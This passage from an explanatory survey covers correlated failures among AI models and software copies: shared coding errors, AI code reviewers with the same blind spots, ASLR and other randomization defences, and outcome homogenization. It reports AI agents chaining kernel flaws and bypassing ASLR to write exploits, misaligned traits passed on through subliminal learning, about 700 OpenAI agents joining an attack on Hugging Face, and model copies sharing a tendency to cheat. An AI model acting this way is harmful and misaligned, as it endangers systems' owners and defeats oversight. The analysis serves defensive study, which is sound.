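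Much of that benefit came from outvoting one bad program. It failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, while no trio failed more than 419 times. For a typical program the gain was smaller, since 56% of single programs never failed, compared with 68% of trios. Voting protects well against one unusually bad program but does little about an error that a third of the programs share. An attacker who found one of the inputs that trigger the circle error could use it to defeat any trio containing two programs from the group of 16.

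*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. About 66% of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than chance would predict on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on extreme inputs, such as the largest ones a problem allows. Voting among five solutions raised the chance of passing every test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently.

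Varying the model mattered most. When all five solutions came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Using several languages helped a little, and varying the instructions hardly helped at all. Even so, the best pair of models was 97% reliable, while the better of the two was 98% reliable on its own, so someone who already knew which model was best would have gained nothing from adding the others.

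Different failures could also have the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty solutions showed 16 different patterns of failure, but the researchers read the code and found that most contained the same error in reasoning. Test results alone can therefore make programs look more diverse than they are. However, the study's figures may overstate the overlap among the best current models, because the stronger models it tested overlapped less with the rest and it left out the largest models available.

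### When AI also checks the code

Many software teams now use AI to review and test code as well as to write it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to this arrangement. A flaw reaches users if the writer makes a mistake and the reviewer misses it. If the reviewer tends to miss mistakes on the same tasks where the writer tends to make them, more flaws get through than multiplying the two error rates would predict.

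Suppose a fifth of tasks are hard. The writer introduces a flaw in half of the hard tasks and in none of the easy ones, so 10% of all tasks have a flaw. The reviewer misses 60% of flaws in hard tasks and 10% in easy ones, which averages 20% over all tasks. Multiplying the two averages suggests that a flaw gets through in 2% of tasks. But all the flaws are in hard tasks, where the reviewer misses 60% of them, so the true figure is 6%.

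Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often a reviewer misses the writer's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that someone else planted. In the example, if the planted flaws are spread evenly over all tasks, those rates are 60% and 20%, a ratio of three. A ratio of one would indicate independence. The measure is useful because the usual safeguard, giving the review to a separate department or company, may achieve little if the writer and reviewer use the same model.

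The paper contains no new experiment. Its central claim, which Ghanem labels a hypothesis, is that models with a common origin will fail together when one writes a piece of software, another defends it and a third attacks it. The results for pairs of programs make this plausible, as does evidence that language models often make the same errors on general questions, but nobody has tested it across all three roles.

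Some evidence suggests that different models write similarly insecure code. Ghanem cites a study in which Tihanyi and colleagues examined about 331,000 programs from nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same coding errors. The security company Veracode reports in *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* that code from more than 100 models passed its security tests only 56% of the time on average. This figure shows that insecure code is common, but not that the models make the same mistakes.

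Two programs can also contain the same kind of error without sharing the same flaw. If programs from two models both fail to check the length of an input, an attacker will usually still need a separate exploit for each, because the mistake occurs in different code. Similar errors help the attacker less directly, by showing where to look. The situation is closer to a true monoculture when many developers give a model the same request and get nearly the same code back. Nogueira and colleagues found that solutions from one model were much more alike than solutions from different models, so this risk is greatest for developers who all use the same model.

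Some checks do not depend on an AI model's judgement. A fuzzer, for instance, feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs and records which ones make it crash. It can catch a memory error that both the writer and the reviewer overlooked. Ghanem recommends such tools, along with mathematical proof, for the flaws that they cover. These methods cannot check whether the specification itself is right, which Ghanem leaves to people. A human reviewer may not be independent either, especially after reading the AI's verdict, so Ghanem suggests that people record their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

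### What different AI reviewers find

A test by Echo, a security vendor, seems to point the other way. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo had GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai search the same three open-source projects for vulnerabilities. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 candidate flaws remained. One was found by all three models, 20 were each found by two, and the other 100 were each found by only one.

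Low overlap is to be expected if each model found only a small share of the flaws in the code. The counts imply an average of about 48 candidates per model. If the code contained 300 flaws, all equally easy to find, and each model independently found 48 of them at random, the result would look almost exactly like Echo's.

| Number of models that find a flaw | Expected, with 300 flaws | Echo's result |
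|---|---|---|
| One | 102 | 100 |
| Two | 19 | 20 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |
| None | 178 | Unknown |

The fit does not prove that the models search independently, because other assumptions could produce the same counts. In particular, the code might contain many more flaws that none of the three models can find. Echo's test counts only the flaws that the models found, so it does not measure the danger Ghanem describes, which comes from flaws they all miss.

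The models may also have found different flaws partly by chance, since a model can find different things each time it searches the same code. Mitchell does not compare repeated runs. Other tests suggest that at least some differences are stable. When the security company Vidoc tried two models on a known bug in the OpenBSD operating system, Claude Opus 4.6 found it in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. *Needles and haystacks*, from the security vendor Semgrep, describes two models that succeeded on opposite cases when they examined whole files.

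None of these tests measured whether a model overlooks the kinds of flaws it tends to write. They do give defenders good reason to use more than one model as a reviewer. Under the assumptions in the table, one model misses 84% of the flaws, and three together miss 59%. Attackers can also exploit the differences between models. If a defender has fixed everything one model found, an attacker with a second model would still find about 40 unfixed flaws.

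## Making every copy of a program different

Hiring several teams to write the same program is expensive, and their programs still share mistakes. Automated diversity starts from one program and has a computer vary the details of each copy. The copies work the same for users but differ in details that most exploits rely on, such as where a piece of code sits in memory. The random padding that Forrest and colleagues added in 1997 was an early example. *SoK*, a survey of these methods by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues (2014), compares the protection to cryptography, because in both an attacker can always succeed by a lucky guess and the defender has to make that very unlikely.

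### Random memory addresses

Everything a running program keeps in memory has a numerical address. Many exploits, including buffer overflows, work by making the program jump to an address the attacker chooses. If every machine loads the program at the same address, the attacker can look up the right one on their own copy.

Address space layout randomization (ASLR) shifts a program's code and data in memory by a random amount each time the program starts. An attacker has to know the shift on the machine under attack, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. Users notice almost nothing. The file on disk is the same for everyone, so vendors can still distribute one version. This helps explain why ASLR was the only method of this kind in general use by 2014.

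With *n* random bits there are 2^*n* possible shifts, so a blind guess has a 1 in 2^*n* chance of succeeding. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) tested this protection on a web server running 32-bit Linux, where the attacker had to guess only 16 bits. After each crash the server started a new process with the same shift, so the attacker could try the possibilities one by one, which takes 32,768 guesses on average. In ten trials the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216. The table shows how long attacks at the same speed would take against other numbers of random bits.

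| Random bits | Average number of guesses | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 524,288 | 58 minutes |
| 28 | 134 million | 10 days |
| 40 | 550 billion | 115 years |

A 32-bit system could not randomize much more than 20 bits of an address without major changes to how it managed memory. A 64-bit system has far more addresses and can randomize at least 40 bits, so Shacham and colleagues thought moving to 64 bits was the most promising solution.

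Choosing a new shift after every failed guess adds little protection. It prevents the attacker from eliminating possibilities one by one, but this only doubles the average number of guesses, which is the same as adding one bit of randomness to the shift.

That result assumes the attacker has to guess the whole secret at once. If a program's behaviour shows whether the first eight bits are right, the attacker can find a 40-bit secret in five parts, with at most 256 tries for each, or 1,280 in total instead of about a trillion. Changing the secret after every failure blocks this shortcut, so it can add far more than one bit of security.

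Watching for crashes offers limited protection. An administrator is unlikely to diagnose the problem within 216 seconds. If the server shuts itself down instead, anyone who can crash it can take the site offline. A rule that reacts to ten crashes a minute allows nine guesses a minute, enough to guess 16 bits of randomness in about two and a half days. At that rate, guessing 40 bits would take over 100,000 years.

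Because each machine has its own shift, breaking into one does not help an attacker break into the next. An attacker who sends one guess to each of a million machines can expect to take over about 15 of them if the shift has 16 bits. With 40 bits, the chance of taking over even one is about one in a million. Slammer sent one packet to each address and moved on, so a 16-bit shift would have lengthened its doubling time from 8.5 seconds to more than six days. But a worm that kept guessing at each victim until it got in would lose only a few minutes per victim, if the victim restarted after each crash. Shacham and colleagues therefore concluded that on 32-bit machines this kind of randomization slowed worms only slightly.

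### Windows Vista

Microsoft brought ASLR to a mass market with Windows Vista, which it released to businesses in November 2006 and to consumers in January 2007. Geer, who had lost his job after the 2003 report, told eWeek that he felt "total vindication". He said diversity had gone from "something you can get fired for" to a Microsoft product plan in under three years.

Vista vindicated his diagnosis that identical targets help attackers, but not the 50% cap the report had proposed, because Microsoft had found a way to make its copies differ while still selling one product to nearly everyone. The method's limit was also known at the time. Shacham spoke at the 2007 workshop after which Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to adopt Vista.

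### Scrambled instructions, shuffled code and paired copies

Instruction-set randomization uses a secret key to scramble the numbers that encode a program's instructions, then unscrambles them just before they run. If an attacker inserts ordinary instructions, the unscrambling turns them into nonsense, so the attacker has to know the key. The extra step slows the program, perhaps enough for the user to notice.

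Operating systems began to block injected code with less overhead by letting a program either write to a block of memory or run instructions from it, but not both. According to Larsen and colleagues, this stopped most such attacks with negligible overhead. Attackers responded by stringing together pieces of code that the program already contained. Scrambling doesn't stop these attacks, because the system unscrambles the program's own code correctly.

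Shuffling code at compile time makes that kind of reuse harder. The compiler can put functions in a random order, swap instructions for equivalent ones, or insert instructions that do nothing. ASLR moves a large block of code as a unit, so an attacker who learns one address can work out the rest of the block. Shuffling also changes the distances inside the block, so the attacker has to know the layout of the victim's own copy. Shacham and colleagues estimated that shuffling the entry points of a library could add 10 to 12 bits of randomness.

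Users may notice that the program runs more slowly. Murphy, Larsen and colleagues report in *Software Profiling Options and Their Effects on Security Based Diversification* that measuring which parts of a program run most often can remove much of this slowdown. Many programs spend about 90% of their time in 10% of their code, and the compiler can leave that part mostly unchanged. The vendor also has to produce, store and deliver a different file for each customer. Larsen and colleagues cite work that cut the extra compiling time by up to 92% by reusing repeated steps, but delivering the separate files remains a problem.

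Unlike ASLR, unique files make it harder for attackers to work out what a security update fixed, because the fix is mixed in with random differences between copies. Attackers often compare a program before and after an update to find the fix, then attack people who haven't installed it. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao et al., 2026) measured how much this comparison helps an AI agent. On 20 tasks, OpenAI's Codex wrote working exploits for 10% of the old programs when given only those, and for 25% when also given the updated versions. The study did not test shuffled copies, so it doesn't show whether shuffling would remove this advantage.

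Another approach runs two variants side by side. A monitor gives both the same input and stops them if they behave differently. Suppose one variant keeps everything in the lower half of memory and the other keeps everything in the upper half. No address is valid in both, so an exploit that relies on a particular address can take over at most one variant. The other crashes, and the monitor stops the attack, even if the attacker knows both layouts. To succeed, the attacker needs an input that makes both variants go wrong in the same way.

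This protection doesn't depend on keeping a secret, but it roughly doubles the computing work, and users lose the service whenever the variants disagree. It is also easy to get wrong. Davis, Larsen and colleagues (2018), in *Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity*, give examples of randomization methods that are safe on their own but open to attack when combined in a side-by-side system.

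### What randomization can't reach

If a program leaks a single address, an attacker can often work out the random shift, whether it has 16 bits or 40. A failed attack can cause such a leak, because the record a program saves when it crashes may contain the secret, as Schneider warned.

Attackers therefore often need one flaw that reveals an address and another that lets them use it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model did this with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In nearly a dozen cases, the model combined two, three or four flaws to take full control of a machine where it already had an ordinary account. It also found Linux kernel flaws that attackers could trigger remotely, but it did not manage to exploit any of them. FreeBSD, another operating system, does not randomize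 its kernel's location in memory, so the model did not have to find an address leak before exploiting a 17-year-old flaw over the network.

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken defences that merely make an attack tedious, but they count kernel randomization among the "hard barriers" that will remain important. This seems to overrate randomization a little. Guessing 40 bits is out of reach for any attacker, but an attacker who finds one leak doesn't need to guess, and AI models have become good at that kind of search.

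Randomization also does not fix errors in a program's logic, as Forrest and colleagues acknowledged in 1997. If a login page accepts an empty password, every randomized copy will accept one too. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many flaws of this kind, including one in a cryptography library that let an attacker bypass the certificate check.

### How the defences held in 2026

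The PHP flaws of October 2026 tested ASLR on real servers. In *Picking apart PHP2Shell*, the security researcher AndrewMohawk (2026) explains that an attacker who triggered the flaws still needed the memory addresses in the running PHP process to run commands. These addresses varied with the PHP version, processor type and server setup.

By October 23, two days after the patches came out, the security company VulnCheck had an exploit that got past ASLR on common 64-bit servers. According to OpenNET's *Для уязвимостей PHP2Shell анонсирован первый эксплоит, обходящий рандомизацию адресов* (2026), it used addresses that leaked through PHP's error messages, and owners could close the leak by turning off error display. Hundreds of prototype exploits had appeared online by then, but VulnCheck judged that only a few worked and that just one could get past ASLR. Nobody had confirmed a successful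 break-in by that date, according to Kovacs's *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (2026). ASLR did not stop a skilled team, but it seems to have given owners a few extra days to install the patches and kept out most of the people who were trying.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *ExploitGym*. They gave AI agents 898 known flaws, each with an input that triggered it, and two hours per flaw to write a working exploit. They first ran the cases with the standard defences off, then reran the successful cases with the defences on. The table shows the number of successes for the two best models.

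| Target | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Some agents got around ASLR by changing only the last part of an address, which gives the position within a block of memory. ASLR moves whole blocks, so that position stays the same and the attacker doesn't need to know how far the block moved.

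These figures do not show how much of the drop was due to randomization, because Wang and colleagues turned on other defences at the same time. Part of the drop may also be chance, since an agent that succeeds once can fail when it tries again. In CyberBinGym, Codex ran three times on each of 20 tasks and succeeded in 7 of the 60 runs. Those successes came from five tasks, so Codex failed in 8 of its 15 runs on tasks that it could solve.

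The same caution applies to Wijayadi and colleagues' test of defences. They took the 20 programs that Codex had exploited and rebuilt them with standard protections, including the setting that lets ASLR move a program's own code. Codex then exploited only two of them. In one case it worked out the memory layout from addresses in the program's diagnostic messages, and in the other it connected repeatedly until a guess was right. Both methods were familiar by 2004. A third program was safe partly because it changed a secret guard value with every connection, so Codex could not guess the value one part at a time.

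### Giving each user a different AI model

Copies of an AI model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. ASLR can protect the software that runs the model, but it doesn't stop a jailbreak, which exploits how the model answers prompts and doesn't depend on memory addresses.

Rearranging the weights would not help either. A developer could shuffle the neurons in each layer of a network and reconnect them to match, so that no two copies had the same file. But every copy would still give the same answer to every input, so a jailbreak for one would work on all of them. In this respect a jailbreak is like an error in a program's logic. To prevent one jailbreak from working on every copy, the copies have to behave differently when someone attacks them but alike the rest of the time.

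Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, tried this with models that classify images. They imagined an attacker who buys a self-driving car, tests thousands of slightly altered road signs on it, and puts up one that fools it in the hope of fooling other cars. If all the cars have identical models, the sign will fool them all. In a test with traffic signs and one method of attack, altered images that fooled one copy also fooled another 6.5% of the time when each copy had been trained separately from a different random start. Separate training is expensive, so the team also modified a single trained model in a different way for each buyer, which cut the rate to 0.5%.

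One version of their method adds small distortions to each copy's outputs, which steer the attacker's search towards mistakes that only that copy makes. The copies may still share weaknesses inherited from the original, so a search that avoided the distortions' influence might find an attack that works on every copy. The protection also shrinks gradually as more buyers pool their copies, and the method assumes that the attacker can't run many tests on the victim's copy.

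Separate training may also protect less than the 6.5% suggests. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that an image altered to fool one model often fools others trained on different data, or even models of a completely different type. Attackers can improve their chances by choosing images that fool their own model by a wide margin.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to chatbots. A developer could give each customer slightly different weights, vary the model's hidden instructions, or reword each request at random before the model reads it. Rewording would probably defeat jailbreaks that depend on an exact string of odd characters. It would do less against a jailbreak that tells the model a persuasive story, because rewording that preserves the meaning of honest requests would also preserve the story. An attacker could also test jailbreaks against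 many random versions and keep one that works on most of them. By contrast, an exploit that needs an exact memory address fails if the guess is even slightly wrong.

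## What foundation models share and how often they err together

A buyer who wants variety can use models from several companies instead of randomizing one model. The protection this gives depends on what those models have in common, and products with different names can share a great deal.

### Where AI products overlap

Many AI products are software built around a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers and serves many products. These products share the model's weaknesses, and a faulty change by the developer can reach all of them at once, much as CrowdStrike's update reached many computers. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. They also warned that models that seem independent can share weaknesses.

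The number of available models is a poor measure of how varied they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that one leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 2,000 in 2025. Many such models descend from a few open-weight families, whose developers publish the weights for others to adapt. Related models can share mistakes. When two of Meta's Llama models both got an exam question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Meta had based one of the two, which handles images as well as text, on a related text-only model.

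Buyers can't always tell which models are related. Palmyra-X, from the company Writer, and Google's text-unicorn gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

Models with no common ancestor may still have learned from the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers about the world's writing systems from four model families, all of which draw on web text. All four made similar errors. The web may be the common cause, but the companies also use similar training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

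Safety training may also overlap. If two developers use similar methods to train their models to refuse similar lists of requests, both models may have the same gaps.

Products also share software other than models. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that lets a program call models from many companies through one interface. Such an attack can reach a team that uses several companies' models to avoid depending on one, because all its requests pass through the same code. Online services can create the same dependence. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a study of how often models fail together, tested 67 models from 21 providers through one service, OpenRouter.

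| What products share | What can affect all of them | Does adding another company's model help? |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | A bad update, an outage or a jailbreak | Yes |
| Open weights | A flaw in the original that adaptation left in place | Only if the new model has a different ancestor |
| Training data | The same gap or false belief | Partly |
| A teacher model | Mistakes copied from the teacher's answers | Only if the new model had a different teacher |
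| Safety-training methods | The same kinds of request left uncovered | Partly |
| A software library | Malicious or broken code | No |
| A cloud provider | An outage | Only if the new model runs elsewhere |

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

In distillation, a student model can learn its teacher's visible mistakes because it trains on the teacher's wrong answers. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) showed that a student can also acquire traits that don't visibly appear in the data.

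In one experiment, researchers gave a teacher model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on those numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without that training. The researchers call this subliminal learning, and they also used it to pass on misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful tendencies that the developer did not intend.

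Developers often filter a teacher model's outputs before training a student on them. Filtering may not stop the student from picking up the teacher's traits, because the signal is not in the meaning of the data, according to the researchers' summary, *Subliminal Learning*. They found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model. A plausible explanation is that the trait and the number sequences depend on the same weights, so training a near-identical model to copy the numbers would also move the weights that produce the trait towards the teacher's. The mechanism remains unclear, however, and the traits tested were mostly simple ones, such as favourite animals and trees, according to a press summary from Nature Asia.

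Researchers had found subliminal learning in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, and in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) challenges how general the effect is. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If the effect depends on LoRA, developers who retrain the whole model may not see it. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

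If subliminal learning requires both models to share a base model, it is mainly a risk within one developer's line of models or among descendants of the same open weights. A company that distils a rival's model into one with a different base would still copy that model's visible errors, but probably not its hidden traits.

Copies of one model share dispositions as well as flaws, so if one copy tends to cheat on a certain kind of task, the others probably do too. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but the agents were communicating, so their decisions to join were not independent.

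### Why agreement alone misleads

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) gives the example of two models that are each right on 90% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. If each model is right only half the time, their results match on 50%.

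A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

*k* = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. Suppose the two 90% accurate models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions. Then *k* is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, and the models fail together on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%.

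Goel and colleagues refined this into CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer. A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent ones would, and the maximum is 1. Kim and colleagues used a simpler measure for exam questions, which is how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. With three wrong options, random choices would match a third of the time.

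These measures show that models err together, but not why. Difficult inputs alone can produce a high score. In the earlier example, where each of the hardest 1% of inputs makes half of all programs fail, any two programs have an error consistency of about 0.5.

A tempting wrong answer has a similar effect. If 70% of mistakes on a question go to one wrong option and 15% to each of the other two, two independent models that both answer wrongly will pick the same option 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), compared with a third of the time if mistakes were spread evenly. Errors in the answer key also increase agreement, because models that all give the right answer will all count as wrong. This could make the best models look especially alike, because they make few real mistakes and so errors in the key account for a larger share of the answers counted as wrong.

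*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it examined got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000 in a test called MMLU-Pro. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share was spread evenly across these questions, from about 23%, as random guessing would produce, to 100%, where every model gave the same wrong answer.

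### Abler models make more similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues used three datasets. The first two were answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. For the third, they had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both models were wrong | 42% | 60% |
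| Expected if they chose wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs of models above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |

Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with more agreement. On HELM, coming from the same company added about two percentage points, but accuracy mattered much more. They estimated that two models of average accuracy from different companies would make the same mistake 60% of the time, or 74% if each were one standard deviation more accurate. On the Hugging Face data, the same gain in accuracy added about five points, less than coming from the same company (seven) or having the same base architecture (eight).

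Goel and colleagues reached a similar result with CAPA. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers, to rule out distillation or shared weights within a company as an explanation. More accurate models made more similar errors on both MMLU-Pro and a second test, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Preliminary evidence suggested that a different architecture might not be enough to make a model's errors more distinctive.

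They also found that models favour similar models when grading answers. Nine models graded 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions against 41% for the small Qwen. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

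Both papers passed peer review for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, but they cover models that are now old. *FinGREAT* (2026), a smaller comparison, includes two recent models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which classified 483 financial passages. Each misclassified 35, and 27 of those were the same passages. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only two or three. The figures imply an error consistency of about 0.75. Only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models in the test, so a few less accurate models were right on passages that both leading models got wrong. The shared errors may have been on hard or ambiguous passages, but the counts aren't enough to tell.

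### How much of the overlap is difficulty

Goel and colleagues largely dismissed this explanation because models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (August 2026), Zinner concluded instead that most of the overlap was consistent with difficulty and did not show a hidden monoculture. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median CAPA score was 0.498, but the median correlation between models' errors was −0.018 after adjusting for difficulty.

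CAPA and the adjusted correlation are different measures, which limits how far the two figures can be compared. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be included in the comparison. Zinner also published the study on a website, Future Shock, but the files provided are not enough to rerun every analysis from the raw answers.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, provide a firmer basis for the same point by reanalysing Kim and colleagues' data with item response theory. Garg also co-wrote the Kim paper, and Raghavan helped introduce the idea of algorithmic monoculture. Item response theory, which designers of school exams use, estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, and predicts from these how likely the model is to answer correctly. If two models fail together more often than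 predicted, the excess may indicate monoculture.

Adjusting for question difficulty sharply reduced the correlations between models' errors, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. But the method must infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so questions that expose a weakness shared by every model will look hard.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained 40 random forests, a type of program, which should make similar errors. When they analysed only the random forests, the excess correlation disappeared. It came back when they added 17 programs of other types, which got some of the "hard" cases right. They saw the same pattern when they analysed OpenAI's language models alone and then added models from other companies.

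This circularity weakens Zinner's result in particular. If 60% of models miss a question, the method sets the question's difficulty so that the predicted miss rate is also about 60%. The models' departures from prediction then roughly cancel out on every question, which forces the average correlation between models close to zero. The method would therefore tend to produce a median near zero whether or not the models shared a cause of error. It can still show whether some groups of models resemble each other more than the rest.

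The evidence on such groups conflicts. In the Hugging Face data, Jo and colleagues found two clusters that matched developers more closely than they matched subjects such as mathematics. They took this as evidence of some real monoculture. They could not decide whether the same was true of HELM, whose models may be too alike for the method to work. Zinner found clusters of failures that hardly matched developers, but also gave ten models 1,500 new questions and, after the adjustment, found a small positive correlation of 0.068 between models from different families.

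Measuring difficulty without using the models avoids this circularity. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) did this with 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question. Kohli took their majority answer as correct and used their disagreement to measure difficulty. Nine models from seven families then voted. If they had erred independently, given the difficulty of each question, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli measured difficulty more finely.

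Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how difficult a question is for models, because questions that divide people may be easy for models, and vice versa. Difficulty also does not explain a pattern in the models' errors. All nine models answered 51 questions incorrectly, and about half of their answers to these were "contradiction", although that was the correct answer to only a sixth of all questions. The models seem to have shared a looser definition of contradiction than people use.

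Together, the studies leave little doubt that models from different companies fail together far more often than independent models would. Part of this overlap comes from hard questions, but there is no agreed way to measure how much. The cause matters to someone choosing models, because changing suppliers can remove errors that come from a shared ancestor or teacher model, but not errors on questions that are hard for every current model.

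### What another model adds

If *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of *n* voters, the panel carries about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*)

independent voters. In Kohli's main test *φ* was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The best single model was right 71.8% of the time, almost as often as the whole panel.

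*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote those that were right.

No method that picks one of the models' answers can succeed when all of them are wrong. Chen points out that the correlation between pairs, which most studies report, does not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each fail two questions out of four, and each pair fails one question in common. The three models may all fail the same question, or there may be no question that all three fail, and the correlation between pairs is the same in both cases.

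| | First case: models that fail | Second case: models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| Question 2 | A and C | A |
| Question 3 | B and C | B |
| Question 4 | None | C |

Every pair has the same overlap in both cases, but only in the second does a question defeat all three models.

In Chen's test, all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%. A computer graded the answers by matching them to a key, so some of the 17 may reflect errors in the key. When Chen asked a set of science questions without answer options, all the models missed the same 12.7%. Multiple choice can hide such shared failures, because at least one of 67 models is likely to guess correctly.

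For a pair of models where one checks the other's judgement, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both accept the same false claim. If each model wrongly accepts a share *p* of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, it simplifies to

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

When two models each have an error rate *p* of 10% and the correlation *ρ* between their errors is 0.36, both accept 4.2% of false claims. Lowering *ρ* to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. Keeping *ρ* at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 7% reduces it to 2.8%.

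These correlations come from the paper's own tests on 15 open-weight models. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate checker can therefore matter more than choosing one from another company.

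Gorbett and colleagues point out that some shared errors are detectable even when nobody knows the right answer. If two models each accept both that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, they look the same as two models that agree on the truth. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, therefore recommends adding different kinds of checks, such as human review and fixed rules. A calculator would catch the error about 61 whatever the two models had learned.

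## When many decision-makers use the same algorithm

Shared errors can do harm even when nobody tries to exploit them. Suppose two employers each reject 20% of applicants. If they judge independently, 4% of applicants are rejected by both (0.2 × 0.2). If they use the same algorithm, they reject the same people, so 20% are rejected by both.

| Out of 100 applicants | Independent judgements | One shared algorithm |
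|---|---|---|
| Accepted by both employers | 64 | 80 |
| Accepted by one | 32 | 0 |
| Accepted by neither | 4 | 20 |

Both columns contain 160 acceptances, so the shared algorithm leaves the total number of rejections unchanged but concentrates them on fewer people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) named this effect outcome homogenization and measures it by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. Here the ratio is 20/4, or 5. The ratio means little without the share itself, because if each employer rejected only 1% of applicants, a shared algorithm would give a ratio of 100 while shutting out one applicant in 100.

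### Two firms and a better ranking

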